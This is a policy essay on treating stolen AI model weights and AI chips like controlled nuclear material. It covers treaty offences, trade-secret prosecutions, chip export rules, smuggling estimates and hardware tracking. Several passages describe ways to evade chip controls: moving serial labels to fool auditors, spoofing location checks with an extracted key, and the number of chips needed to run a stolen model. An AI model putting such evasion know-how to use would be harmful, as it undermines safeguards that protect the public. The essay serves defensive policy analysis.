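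The Nuclear Terrorism Convention covers a wider range of materials but requires more proof of intent. It applies to all radioactive material, including the caesium in some hospital equipment, which a terrorist could scatter with ordinary explosives. The text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2014) makes it a crime to possess such material with intent to kill, cause serious injury or do substantial damage. Using the material to force a government to do something is also a crime. A smuggler who only wants to be paid falls outside the possession offence, unless he knows he is helping a group with such plans.

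Under these definitions, someone who steals plutonium from a weapons store purely to sell it may commit no offence under either treaty, because the 1980 convention does not apply to material kept for military purposes, even after the amendment. The country that was robbed would surely punish the thief under its own law, and paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 requires every state to have laws against nuclear weapons in private hands. But if the thief fled abroad, no other country would have a clear duty under these treaties to extradite or prosecute him.

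### Extradite or prosecute

Suppose a technician steals uranium from a civilian plant in Kazakhstan and the police find him in Turkey. Both countries belong to the 1980 convention. Kazakhstan must have a law that lets its courts try him, because the theft took place there. Turkey must have a law that lets its courts try him if it does not extradite him, even if he is not Turkish and did nothing wrong in Turkey. In that case, it must also pass the case to its prosecutors "without exception whatsoever and without undue delay".

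The duty ends once the case reaches prosecutors, who can still drop it if it is weak. Under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, they must decide as they would for any other grave offence.

Under both treaties, a country may not refuse extradition solely because the crime was political, a defence that often protected rebels and assassins under older extradition law. It may refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinion, but then it must refer the case to its own prosecutors. Some governments extradite their own citizens only if any sentence is served at home, and the Nuclear Terrorism Convention allows this.

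Most known smuggling cases have ended in the country where police made the arrest, so they provide little evidence of how well the duty works. In 2006 Georgian police caught Oleg Khintsagov, a Russian trader, with about 80 grams of uranium enriched to almost 90%, and a court jailed him for about eight years. In 2010 they arrested two Armenians with 18 grams, who received 13 and 14 years. In Moldova a court gave Teodor Chetrus five years after he tried to sell enriched uranium in 2011. The alleged organiser escaped. He lived in Transnistria, a breakaway region that Moldova does not control, and treaties help little where no member government can make an arrest.

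Undercover buyers were central to these cases. The amounts were far below the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg, though some sellers claimed they could get more.

### Categories of material, and its return

An annex to the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* sorts material into three categories, so that guards protect the most dangerous material best. The main thresholds are:

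| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g | More than 15 g |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg | More than 15 g |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg |

When nuclear material is stored during international transport, Category III material needs a place with controlled access. Category II material also needs a barrier, few entrances and constant surveillance. For Category I, the state must also admit only people whose trustworthiness it has checked, and the guards must be in close contact with response forces. Irradiated fuel can be classed one category lower while it is so radioactive that a thief could hardly handle it.

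Category I starts at a quarter of a significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for uranium. These low thresholds make it harder to collect enough for a bomb from several poorly guarded places. But members are required to apply these levels only to international transport. Under the amendment, they are to apply twelve general principles domestically, including a graded approach, "insofar as is reasonable and practicable".

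Both treaties also require members to help each other find and return stolen nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, a country that seizes radioactive material must first make it harmless and keep any nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. After the trial, it returns the material, normally to the country that owns it or from which it was stolen. If returning it would be illegal, the country can keep it for peaceful use or pass it to another that may lawfully hold it. The treaty can set such precise rules because the stolen material is a physical object that can be in only one place.

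### Who has joined

More than 160 countries belong to the 1980 convention. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists 136 parties to the amendment, and the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* lists 120 parties to that convention, though both totals may have risen since. Iran and North Korea have joined neither convention. Pakistan has accepted the amendment but has not joined the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, which Israel has signed but not ratified.

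The United States pressed for Resolution 1540 in 2004 and signed the Nuclear Terrorism Convention in September 2005, but took ten years to ratify the convention. The Senate approved the convention and the amendment in 2008. Congress then had to write the offences into American law, and members argued for years about whether to add the death penalty and wider wiretapping powers. Congress passed the legislation in June 2015, and the United States ratified both treaties later that year. Hardly anyone in Congress opposed the aim of either treaty. An AI treaty would have opponents, so it could easily take longer.

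Neither convention has inspectors. Members report their laws and the outcomes of prosecutions, though the 1980 convention does not require them to share information about a theft if both the suspect and the material stayed in the country. Some members have opted out of the clause that sends disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, according to NTI.

### What the law already does about stolen weights

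No treaty deals specifically with theft of AI model weights, so prosecutors have to use laws on trade secrets and computer crime.

American law punishes the theft of trade secrets with up to ten years in prison. The best-known AI case is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) describes the files as covering Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but does not mention model weights. Ding had meanwhile founded a company in China. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors alleged that an intern used Ding's identification card while he was abroad to make him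 appear to be in the office.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned all seven espionage convictions for lack of such evidence. In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*.

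The result suggests two problems with prosecuting the theft of weights. If the crime requires proof of the thief's purpose, that is hard to prove, even against someone who was setting up a company in the country concerned. And trade-secret law protects the owner's business, so a court has no special reason to consider what a terrorist might do with the weights.

The information must also still be secret. In July 2026 an American appeals court threw out a $40 million verdict because the jury instructions had wrongly required the defendant to prove that the information was easy to obtain lawfully. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Reverses $40 Million Trade Secret Verdict* explains that the federal statute requires the owner to prove that it was not. The case was civil, but the same definition of a trade secret applies in criminal cases. Once a leaked model is on public download sites, its developer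 may struggle to show that it is still secret.

Computer-crime law covers outsiders who break into a company's systems, but it works less well against staff. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not broken the main federal hacking statute, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose job includes opening the weights file probably does not break the statute by copying the file to sell.

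The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, is the first global treaty on the subject. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) describes two groups of offences: attacks on computers and data, such as hacking and ransomware, and older crimes that the internet makes easier, such as fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. Hacking into a company to copy its weights would fall into the first group. Members can ask each other to preserve electronic evidence quickly, through contact points that answer at any hour. Otherwise, a foreign company could delete a server's records before a formal request arrived.

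By November 2026, the cybercrime treaty had 95 signatories, but only three countries had ratified it. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026) names them as Vietnam, Qatar and Azerbaijan, and reports that the treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, did not sign at the Hanoi ceremony. Qatar has rejected three of the treaty's articles, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl.

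The convention's duty to extradite or prosecute is also narrower than the nuclear one. A country has to prosecute mainly when it refuses extradition because the suspect is its own citizen, so a foreign thief who had settled there might avoid both extradition and prosecution.

Governments are already discussing a supplementary protocol with more offences, and *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the dispute over the treaty's next steps. China's proposals include intellectual-property offences, and Russia's include the criminal use of AI. An offence of stealing weights might fit between the two sets of proposals, but in January 2026 the members could not even agree on rules of procedure for their conference.

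### An offence on the nuclear pattern

If governments drafted a treaty offence for weights, the nuclear conventions would supply most of the elements:

1. The offence covers the weights of models that a regulator has placed in a category according to what they can do. Quantity cannot set the category, as it does for plutonium, because one copy of a model is as useful as a thousand.
2. It is a crime to copy, take, send or publish these weights without authority, or to demand them by threats. Attempts and knowing assistance also count.
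3. The suspect must have meant to do this and known that he had no authority. Prosecutors do not have to prove that he wanted money or was working for a foreign government.
4. A separate and graver offence covers anyone who possesses the weights with intent to kill, cause serious injury or do substantial damage.
5. Courts have jurisdiction where the file was, where the suspect acted and in his own country. Any other member that finds him must extradite or prosecute, and may not refuse because his motives were political.
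6. A country that seizes a copy keeps what it needs as evidence, deletes the rest and warns other governments.

The treaty would also have to specify whether "authority" comes from the owner or the state. In the nuclear conventions, the word refers to authority under the law, so a company cannot give plutonium it owns to whomever it likes.

An employee who sells weights is the easiest case, and American trade-secret law already covers it. The draft offence would add a duty on other countries to try him or send him back. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia, so he could now live safely in either country unless it joined the draft treaty. If he knew that the buyer planned violence, he would also be an accomplice to the graver offence.

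Existing law is weaker against an employee who publishes weights out of conviction, because the federal trade-secret crime requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically. A prosecutor could argue that every rival benefits, but a jury might not accept that someone who gave the file away was after economic gain. The draft offence would cover him because it does not depend on motive. It should, since publication gives the model to everyone and so may do more harm than a sale. It would still deter him less than someone who steals for money, because a person acting on conviction may accept prison. Klaus Fuchs, who spied out of ideology, was sentenced to 14 years in prison. As with exit duties, the offence would need an exception for staff who report dangers to a regulator, but they can do that without releasing the model.

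A firm that releases its own model has not stolen anything. If "authority" means the owner's consent, the firm commits no offence. If it means a state licence, publishing a model in a controlled category without one becomes a crime, and the treaty bans some open releases. Governments disagree so strongly about open models that this would probably make the treaty fail. It would be wiser to base the theft offence on the owner's consent and leave releases to separate rules.

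In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which the company had shared with selected researchers. Many people downloaded them, and none appears to have been charged. The nuclear conventions treat possession as a crime only if it is likely to cause serious harm or the holder intends to cause it. The same limit should apply to AI weights, because otherwise thousands of curious students would become criminals and the police could investigate only a few of them. Prosecutors should concentrate on people who post the file, knowingly keep it online, or plan to do harm with it.

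The draft offence would achieve least against hackers who work for a state. The nuclear conventions exclude the official activities of armed forces, and governments would insist on the same exclusion for their cyber units. Even without it, a government would not prosecute people for obeying its orders. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking into companies, and none has stood trial. The offence could still apply to a state hacker who steals for himself outside his official work, but only if his government chose to hand him over.

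### What a prosecution can do when copies remain

When the Georgian police arrested Khintsagov, they also seized the uranium he was smuggling. Arresting someone who was selling AI weights would yield a suspect and a copy, but even after searching his devices and accounts, investigators could not prove that he had not sold other copies or left them elsewhere. The rules on returning stolen material work well for plutonium but would be pointless for weights, since the owner still has the file.

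Criminal law can still help prevent theft. Few employees can open the weights of an unreleased model, so an insider who stole them would have good reason to fear discovery, provided that the company logs who copies what. Insiders also have good careers to lose. But a year in prison seems unlikely to deter them, given what a leading model might be worth to a buyer. A separate offence of stealing weights could carry heavier sentences, since judges would weigh the danger to the public as well as the owner's loss. It would also cover attempts, so the police could step in while a sale was still being negotiated.

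After a theft, quick police action matters more than the severity of the punishment. A thief who has copied a model may hold the only stolen copy for days or weeks while he looks for a buyer. If police seize it in that time, they may still contain the loss, and the cybercrime convention's rapid preservation of evidence would help them trace him. Once the file is on public sites, police can have some copies taken down and make it harder to find, but a determined group will probably get it.

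For stolen AI weights, the nuclear conventions' duty to warn would be more useful than their rules on returning what was stolen. When there is a theft or a credible threat of one, members of the 1980 convention must inform other countries that appear to be concerned as soon as possible. A government that quickly learned thieves had a dangerous model could alert the banks, hospitals and laboratories most at risk. But a company can report only what it has noticed. Ding copied files for about a year, and prosecutors did not charge him until ten months after that.

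## AI chips as a controlled material

Unlike a model's weights, an AI chip is a physical object with a serial number, so governments could in principle guard chips as they guard uranium. How much this would hinder a terrorist group depends on how many chips the group needs, and training a leading model takes more than ten thousand times as many chips as running one.

### How many chips a group needs

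Developers measure the size of a training run in operations (single additions or multiplications). One example is a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on chips that each do 10¹⁵ a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip.

1. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% efficiency, each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.
2. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations over the whole run.
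3. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by 3.1 × 10²¹ gives about 160,000 chips.

Memory is the main constraint on running a finished model, because the chips have to hold all the weights at once. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,050 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them can hold the model. Each conversation also needs working memory, so an operator would want a few more. Two standard servers with eight chips each would probably be enough for a handful of users.

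| | Training in 90 days | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 160,000 | 14 |
| Price, at $30,000 a chip | $4.8 billion | $420,000 |
| Power for the chips alone, at 700 watts each | 112 megawatts | 10 kilowatts |

Ten kilowatts is about what four electric kettles draw. The training run would take about 2,800 years on the 14 chips.

Both numbers can shrink. A group that could spend a year on training would need about 40,000 chips, and better methods would reduce that further. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the number of chips needed to run the model, with some loss of quality. But training would still take far more chips than running the model. Good chip accounting could therefore stop a group from training a frontier model, but could hardly stop it from running one whose weights it already had.

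Accounting for chips would still limit how much the group could do. One copy of the model can answer several requests at a time, but a thousand separate copies would need 14,000 chips.

### Chips and the five conditions

Of the five conditions for denying a group a material, AI chips most clearly meet the condition that the group cannot make it. A single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes and packages most of Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Even China struggles to replace Nvidia's chips. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million processors to China, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*.

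Advanced chips are essential for training a model but much less important for running one. The Tom's Hardware article *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* mentions people who adapt gaming cards for AI work.

Few companies make AI chips, but many own them. Nvidia refers to "tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries". Most buyers have ordinary reasons for buying, so an unusual buyer is easy to miss. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes Chinese financing filings in which the developer Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

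Chips should be easier to count than plutonium because they are whole objects, whereas plutonium powder can stick to pipes. But inspectors usually count labels, which can be copied or moved. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee cites press reports of smugglers who heard that an inspection was coming, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other servers. In March 2026, American prosecutors similarly alleged that people linked to the server maker Supermicro had used substitute servers and moved identification labels to deceive auditors.

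The best-documented attempt to count a large stock of chips is Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Megaspeed has reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia audited it in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but gave no number. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The roughly 50,000 chips missing from the first count would be too few for the 90-day training run in the example, but enough to run about 3,500 copies of the model.

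A chip also meets the condition that removing an item leaves its holder without it, since a chip can be in only one place. But a customer on another continent can rent the chip and use it remotely, without anything passing through customs. The provider can at least cut off the customer's access.

Unlike plutonium, chips go out of date, so leaked chips should matter less over time. Prices suggest that this happens slowly. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips have tripled in price and can cost up to $82,000. That makes sense because running models often depends more on memory than speed, and an old chip can hold part of a new model.

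### Export rules in December 2026

Most of the law on AI chips is American. Since 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted exports of advanced chips to China and some other countries. The restrictions cover chips made with American inputs and technology, including those made in Taiwan.

The rules measure a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 scores about 16,000. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rules in January 2025 controlled any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more, along with some slower chips with high performance relative to their area.

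The rules have changed direction several times:

- In January 2025 the Biden administration set quotas for most of the world, equal to about 50,000 high-end chips per country, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Nobody ever enforced them.
- In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China, and began to review each case. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 Nvidia H200 chips have entered mainland China this way.
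- In June 2026 the bureau confirmed that companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country need a licence wherever they operate, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
- On 19 November 2026 a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), extended control to rental and formally abolished the unused quotas.

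Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China, Macau or 21 other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a cluster. A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence then. Exporters must keep evidence of the data centre's checks on its customers and treat a refusal to provide this evidence as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

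The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if they file reports. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

The part on rental may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to say its rules did not cover selling computing power as a service, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. The bureau had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have explicitly let it regulate such sales.

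Congress is close to adding more curbs. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to put three bills into the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and comparable chips for at least 18 months, and another covers the machines that make chips. The third, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of exported chips or monitor the inventory. None was law when Eastland wrote, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

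*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March. It would require exported chips to have such a mechanism within a year of becoming law, and would accept "periodic on-site audits" as one. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that unless inspections are random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be, owners will hide violations beforehand, as the smugglers with the duplicated serial numbers more or less did.

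### How many chips have leaked

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers have estimated the total in several ways.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the earliest careful attempt to estimate chip smuggling into China, in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied that some 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024 (CNAS 2025). They called these data "patchy and likely unreliable". They combined the data with other evidence in a probabilistic model and estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China during 2024.

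Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimated the scale of smuggling in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Indictments and investigative reporting accounted for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Since much smuggling goes undetected, the report estimated the total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90% confidence. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power and four times what the example training run needs.

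A third method compares the customs records of two countries. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This applies material accounting to trade, and as at a nuclear plant, a discrepancy does not prove diversion. Countries can record the same shipment differently, so the gap of about $3 billion is a reason to investigate, not a measurement of smuggling.

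The remaining estimates differ widely. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, draws on Chinese government records and trade data. The totals it documents for two of the routes are only in the millions of dollars, because it counts chips only where a record names them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts that into as many as 1.5 million processors, though SemiAnalysis has not published a count. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and cites court cases that involved less than half of one per cent of controlled products, but court cases include only smugglers whom the authorities caught.

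Epoch AI's range is the most useful of these because its lower end is based on documented cases, though its median depends on a guess about how much has gone undetected.

All of these estimates concern chips going to China, mostly to large companies, and provide no evidence that any terrorist group has bought them. They do show that a black market exists and that it is large compared with what such a group would need. The average seller of loose cards in the 2025 search had 28 times as many in stock as a group wanting 14 chips would need. Even Nvidia's figure implies a large supply, since half a per cent of 20 million chips would be 100,000.

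### Finding a chip by signal delay

Several of the new controls rely on checking a chip's location remotely. The method uses the speed of light, which no signal can exceed and which is about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre.

1. A trusted computer in Singapore, say, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker built in, and sends it back.
3. The computer measures the delay. If the reply takes two thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 400 km there and back, so the chip is within 200 km of Singapore.

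Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but has no way to speed the reply up and make the chip seem nearer.

*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the precision of location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell a data centre in Malaysia from one in China, but not a licensed data centre from a garage in the same city. A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could have an ordinary computer near Singapore answer for a chip that was somewhere else. An owner can also unplug the chip. Because chips also stop responding when they break or sit in storage, the checker would face a steady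 stream of unexplained absences, as nuclear inspectors do with material unaccounted for.

The industry's trade group called chip tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia staff privately told him it is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, must install its Fleet Intelligence software. A program on each server sends data about the chips to Nvidia, and Nvidia combines this data with signal delay to judge whether the chips are where they should be. On the two newest chip generations, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the parts are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's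 *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

Nvidia has not named a start date or a penalty. The software covers just over 100,000 chips, at most about 1% of those Nvidia says are in service.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Location checks can reveal that a chip has moved, but they do not stop it from working. Some researchers therefore want chips that switch themselves off without permission. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, propose adding a separate security processor to each AI chip, sealed inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. A licensing scheme on such hardware could work as follows:

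1. A licensing authority signs a digital permit that lets one particular chip run for three months.
2. Before the permit expires, the owner asks for another, and the authority checks that the chip is where the register puts it.
3. If the chip is missing, the authority refuses, and the chip slows down or stops when the old permit runs out.

This is the only technical measure that could counter a theft of 14 chips, because the thieves would have to break the protection within three months. But it would apply only to future chips, and tens of millions of chips without it are already in use. Aarne and Petrie also warn that people could get around rules on model use by breaking a few devices, although getting around rules on training would require breaking a great many. They accept that malicious actors would probably still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power, and defend the scheme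 as a way to govern the most powerful models.

Buyers also have a reason to distrust the permit system. Whoever controls the permits could shut down another country's data centres, and so could a hacker who got into the authority's systems. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries design the security parts together and justify each choice to one another. If that failed, each bloc could supply its own processor for each chip, and the chip would lock unless the two agreed. Either approach would take years of cooperation between governments that do not currently let each other's inspectors in.

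### Nuclear practices and their chip counterparts

| Nuclear practice | Chip counterpart | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | A register of every advanced chip, with its owner and location | Sellers keep records, and Malaysia plans to make data centres declare chip imports and power use, but there is no international register |
| Seals on containers | Cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine, and tamper-evident enclosures | The proof exists on Nvidia's newest chips; the enclosures are a proposal |
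| Inspection | Visits to buyers (end-use checks), supplier audits and location checks | American officials and Nvidia make them; there is no international inspectorate |
| Verified disposal | Destruction of retired chips in front of witnesses | *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes it, but no government appears to require it |

Malaysia's plan to collect figures on power use is a good idea because they provide a separate check on the paperwork. Grunewald points out that the servers one Bangkok company reportedly bought would have needed over 100 megawatts, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data centres in total. Power figures would not help to find as few as fourteen chips, because only large clusters are hard to hide from the power company.

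Of the missing controls, a disposal requirement would cost owners the most, because an old server can sell for tens of thousands of dollars, far more than its scrap value.

Inspectors who cannot visit every rack would have to check a sample of chips, which detects large losses more reliably than small ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random one in a thousand finished devices, which gives a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. The same formula applies to missing chips. A one-in-a-thousand check would almost certainly detect the loss of 160,000 chips, but would have only a 1.4% chance of detecting the loss of 14. To have a 63% chance of detecting the loss of 14, inspectors would need to check about 7% of all chips, or 700,000 out of every ten million.

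### Cost, privacy and the aim of the controls

Tracking is cheap, and Nvidia gives its software away. The larger costs fall on countries that want data centres. Malaysia has approved about $95 billion of investment in them since 2021, and the shares of two Malaysian builders fell by nearly 20% the day after Washington announced the November rule, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*. Malaysia would bear the cost of a restriction aimed at other countries' companies. To attract willing members, a scheme would have to offer something in return, such as faster licences for countries with good records.

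Software that reports on a chip can compromise its owner's privacy by revealing how busy the owner is and how large its operations are. Outsiders may also be able to see the data. An Israeli security firm, Lava, found 32 banned Nvidia chips in China Telecom's network through a different Nvidia monitoring tool, which outsiders can often reach, sometimes without a password. This exposed an apparent export violation, but a thief could use the same method to find a lawful owner's chips. Regulators could reduce the risk by collecting only an identity and a location, and by giving the data to an independent body instead of the manufacturer.

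The best-supported objection is that the controls are aimed at China. The November rule decides who needs a licence by where a company has its headquarters, and its threshold of 750 chips is more than fifty times the 14 that the example group needs to run a model. An extremist from a country without an embargo could rent that many without coming near the threshold. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, and Beijing is unlikely to help build a register whose main use has been to keep chips from Chinese firms. Defenders can reply that a register works the same way whoever the thief is, and that a universal rule against non-state actors could use the same equipment. They would still have to persuade China, which Epoch AI estimates has been the main destination of the smuggled chips.

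A rule written for non-state actors would instead require every rental company to verify who its customers are, whatever their nationality and however small the cluster they rent. At $3 an hour per chip, renting 14 chips would cost about $1,000 a day, so an identity check would add little to the price. It would catch careless people and push careful ones towards buying chips, which is slower, more expensive and more likely to attract attention. The November rule already requires sellers to ask who is behind a data centre's customers, but only to find out whether it is China or another embargoed state.

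## Model weights as a controlled material

A group that has bought or rented its 14 chips still needs a capable model to run on them. It cannot train a leading model itself, so it has to steal the weights of a closed model or download those of an open model.

### Weights and the five conditions

The weights of a leading closed model clearly meet two of the five conditions for denying a material, because a non-state group cannot make them and only a handful of companies hold them. They only partly meet the condition that the material has no substitute, because a criminal who cannot get the best closed model can often use a free one that is a few months behind.

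The remaining two conditions fail. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so no inventory shows a loss. A company can count its own copies and log who opens them, but its ledger would look the same if a stolen copy existed elsewhere. RAND (2024) notes in its report on securing model weights that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

Removing the file does not end the risk either, because a copy taken earlier works as well as before.

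The size of the weights file helps the owner protect it a little. The example model from the section on chips takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A line that carries a billion bits a second would take two hours and twenty minutes to move the file. A slower line would take longer, and sending answers to users needs far less capacity than moving the weights. The last column below assumes thousand-word answers of about 6,000 bytes each.

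| Capacity of the line | Time to move 1.05 terabytes | Answers it can carry each second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 20 minutes | About 20,000 |
| 100 megabits a second | 23 hours 20 minutes | About 2,000 |
| 1 megabit a second | 97 days | About 20 |

RAND therefore recommends, among other measures against state attackers, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The limit suits an unreleased model that a few hundred researchers use. A popular service sends out so many answers that its limit would have to be too high to delay a thief for long.

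### RAND's five levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. They defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Whom the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
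| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL3 is the level that matters for keeping weights from non-state actors. It is also better founded than the levels meant to stop states, because the experts agreed much more about the capabilities of criminals and insiders than about those of states.

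A company at SL2 keeps its weights on guarded servers, encrypts them and hires outsiders to test its defences, but RAND warns that employees remain one of its biggest risks. To reach SL3, the company also has to give fewer people access, require more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and have staff use the model through software that makes copying difficult. RAND calls for two independent layers of defence as well, because it assumes one will eventually fail.

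RAND said the levels were a guide for security teams, not a complete standard. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, builds on them and sets out requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar scale to research ideas, which are harder to guard than weights because they are spread over documents, code and people's memories, and some can be passed on in a short conversation.

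### What the companies promised, and how secure they are

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made one of the clearest public commitments to protect model weights. Its policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), required its ASL-3 standard to protect weights against criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. The standard covered state programmes only where they used broad, untargeted techniques, which makes it close to RAND's SL3. The paper criticises Anthropic for setting no measurable target and giving only a vague estimate of the resources it would spend, so an outsider could not have tested whether it had kept the commitment. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

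Other companies have promised less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitment.

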